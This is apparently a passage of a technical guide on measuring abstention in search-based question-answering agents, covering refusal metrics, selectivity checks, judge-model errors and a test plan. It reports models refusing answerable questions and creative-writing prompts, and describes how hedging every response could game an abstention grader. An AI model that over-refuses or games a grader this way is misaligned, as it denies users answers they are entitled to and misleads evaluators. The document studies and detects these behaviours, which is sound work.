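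Refusal F1 needs similar care. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) took models that had no search tool and fine-tuned them on responses stripped of facts the base model couldn't reliably recall. On a balanced version of RefuNQ, the set with invented names, refusal F1 was 69.9%, compared with 58.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. But refusing every question would have scored 66.7%. The published precision and recall imply that the model trained on the stripped responses refused 79% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning, but also refused 47% of the answerable ones, compared with 24%. Its accuracy in choosing whether to answer or refuse was only 2.6 percentage points higher.

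The team also used FActScore to measure factual accuracy on 500 biography requests. FActScore counts a refusal as fully supported by evidence, so a model that refused every request would score 100. The model's score rose from 34.1 to 76.4, but its refusals rose from 4 to 252. Among the biographies it did write, the share of supported claims rose from 36.0% to 56.2%, a real but much smaller improvement.

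Measures of resource use can reward refusal too. *Over-Searching* divides an agent's total resource use by its number of correct responses, counting 1 for each generated token, 0.25 for each input token and 500 for each search. With search, the nine models averaged 765 per correct response. The test is balanced between answerable and unanswerable questions, so an agent that refused every question in 20 tokens without searching would be correct on half of them. Its score would be about 40 per correct response, plus the amount added by the prompt's input tokens.

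### Did the agent decline the right questions?

A trained agent that declines more answerable questions than before may have stopped guessing on questions it would have missed, or it may have given up good answers. Comparing its earlier performance on the two groups helps to tell these apart:

selectivity gap = earlier accuracy on questions it still answers − earlier accuracy on questions it now declines

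Suppose the selective agent began as the agent that always answers, and its answers haven't changed on the questions it still attempts. On the test with 200 answerable questions, it declines 72. It used to get 12 of those right (17%) and 88 of the other 128 (69%), a gap of 52 points. If it had declined 72 questions at random, the gap would have been about zero and it would have lost about 36 right answers instead of 12.

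The 272 new refusals in *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* look much closer to random. The withdrawn answers had an earlier overlap score (F1) of 0.70, against 0.75 for the answers that were kept. Adjusting for differences between models reduced that gap to 0.035, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.014 to 0.084. About three-quarters of the withdrawn answers had scored at least 0.5, so the 13 models together lost about three reasonably good answers for each of the 73 false answers to unanswerable questions that they dropped. They also gave 18 new false answers, and a single model accounted for 34 of the net reduction of 55.

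By contrast, one model in the study, Ministral 3 14B, lost almost nothing by refusing more often. It declined 22 more questions after the prompt gained two answerable examples. Its earlier score had averaged 0.08 on those questions, compared with 0.68 on the ones it still answered. These refusals also account for most of the gap in the average across all 13 models for that prompt, so it is best to calculate selectivity for each model separately.

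The study's second check separates changes in answer quality from changes in the decision whether to answer. It adds up the score changes on answerable questions that a model answered both before and after the prompt changed, then adds up all the other score changes. The prompt with the unanswerable example lowered the average score by 0.0126. Changed decisions accounted for a fall of 0.0127, and the quality of the answers hardly changed. For a search agent, the same split would show whether training on unanswerable questions had damaged its ability to search or only made it more reluctant to answer.

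Both checks need enough new refusals to be informative. If the agent newly declines 100 questions and its earlier accuracy on them was near 50%, the margin of error on that accuracy is about 10 points. The earlier answers should also come from several attempts, because one lucky guess can make a justified refusal look like over-refusal.

A more direct test of over-refusal is to let the agent abstain, then ask it for its best answer from the same search results. If those answers are often right, the agent declined questions it could have answered. Che and colleagues' models would have failed this test badly, since they were still right at least 94% of the time when forced to answer easy questions.

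### When the grader misreads an abstention

All these figures depend on recognising an abstention in free text. Matching a fixed phrase misses abstentions such as "none of the passages gives her birthplace", so most teams use a judge model. Yang and colleagues first look for an exact match with the reference and then use a judge model to label the response accurate, incorrect or missing. Measured against human grading, this procedure had an average F1 of 94.7% with ChatGPT as the judge and 98.9% with Llama 3. They average the two judges' results because a model may favour its own responses.

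Judge models can agree with one another and still be wrong. In *Over-Searching*, three judge models agreed with one another on 92.3% of abstention verdicts on average, while the default judge agreed with a person on 84%. The judges may share mistakes, although a single human annotator makes mistakes too. The default judge and the model whose responses it graded were both GPT-4o-mini.

The judge instructions can also reward an agent for hedging every response. For answerable questions, a hedged response still counts as correct if it contains the right answer and no contradiction. For unanswerable questions, a response with enough caveats counts as an abstention. An agent that began every response with "I'm not sure, but it is probably..." could therefore get credit on both halves of the test without deciding whether the evidence supported an answer. To prevent this, a developer can have the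 judge count every response that names an answer as an attempt, however much it hedges, without telling the judge whether the question is answerable.

Premise corrections need a separate accuracy check. The same judge prompt includes instructions to accept a response that questions the premise and to disregard accuracy. "Djokovic didn't play in Australia in 2022 because he had a knee injury" would probably pass, although the injury is made up. A better grader compares the correction with a stored explanation of what is wrong with the premise. It should also mark denials of true premises as wrong, since an agent that disputes every premise would otherwise score well.

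### Tests that don't allow the agent to abstain

Some search tests prevent abstention on purpose. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench, a set of 211 multi-step questions with deliberate ambiguities. An agent can search, answer, or ask a simulated user for a missing detail. But one of the prompts forbids the agent to seek human help, rejects "I cannot answer" and "not found", and tells the agent to keep searching until it has the answer.

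The likely reason is that every question has a known answer, so a refusal would hide how much the agent can find without help. The team gives a similar reason for requiring a best guess when it checked the questions. A model had to guess first from memory, then with up to 25 searches but no clarification. If it guessed correctly, the question might not need a conversation. The full quality check removed 78 of 314 candidate questions, 27 of them at least partly because a model could solve them from memory or without clarification. The check would have missed some of these flaws if the model had been allowed to abstain.

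The main DiscoBench test takes the opposite approach. An agent that guesses correctly at an ambiguous step may continue, but the guess still counts as a missed ambiguity. The results show why precision and recall both matter. When Qwen3.6-Max asked for clarification, it asked the right question 94.7% of the time, but it averaged only 0.07 questions per task, and its F1 for detecting ambiguity was 16.0%.

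*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) forces an answer only when an agent reaches 250 steps or 256,000 tokens, at which point the software tells it to give a final answer based on what it has found. This probably ensures that every long session gets a score and that agents with different stopping habits can be compared. The 335 questions depend on facts from the 90 days before the benchmark was built, and people checked that each has an answer. The judge can mark a response only as correct or incorrect, so "I couldn't find it" counts the same as a wrong name. The best agent, GPT-5.4, averaged 43.2%, and the other 56.8% could be any mixture of wrong answers and admissions that it found no answer.

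In another *LiveBrowseComp* experiment, six models got an average of 26.1% of an older set of questions right without search, counting a question as right if any of four attempts succeeded. When they could search a collection with all the supporting documents removed, they got 6.2% right. *LiveBrowseComp* treats this as evidence that fruitless searching leads agents away from answers they already know. But the prompt without search included an instruction to make a best guess, which the default search prompt lacked. Some of the drop may therefore come from agents that searched, found nothing and correctly reported it. Counting abstentions separately would show how much, and would also make the experiment a good test of how agents handle missing evidence.

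A forced-answer score is still useful for comparing how well agents find answers under a fixed budget. But it doesn't measure how often they would guess in ordinary use, and an agent that would decline to answer when it lacks evidence may score no better than one that makes up an answer. Developers should keep prompts that force an answer out of training, because they would teach the agent to guess.

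### A minimal test plan

A basic test needs two agents: the new one and a control trained in the same way on answerable questions only.

1. **Run both agents on two kinds of pair.** Use 500 questions with their evidence intact and deleted, and 200 false-premise questions with true-premise counterparts. This takes 2,800 sessions. Use the prompt and search limits that users will get, and keep all of these questions out of training.

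2. **Grade without the label.** Have the judge first sort each response into a direct answer, a premise correction, a request for clarification, an abstention or an unfinished session. Only then compare answers and corrections with the references.

3. **Check the grader by hand.** Read 100 responses that it called abstentions and 100 that it called answers, drawn from both agents. If the errors in either group are as large as the difference between the agents, fix the grader before drawing any conclusion.

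4. **Report each kind of question separately.** For intact questions, give the rates of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Give the abstention rate for deleted questions, the rate of true corrections for false premises, and the rate of wrongful denials for true ones.

5. **Measure selectivity.** Compare the control's accuracy on the intact questions that the new agent declines with its accuracy on those the new agent answers. Then ask the new agent for its best answer to each question it declined.

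6. **Weight the results for real use.** Combine the rates according to how often users will ask each kind of question and how much harm a wrong answer does. Calculate the same score for always answering and always refusing. An agent that doesn't beat both isn't worth deploying.

7. **Try some tasks that need no search.** Becker and colleagues found that their model refused 30 of 541 instruction-following prompts, mostly requests for creative writing. A hundred such requests are enough to notice a problem of that size, and a test made up only of factual questions would miss it.
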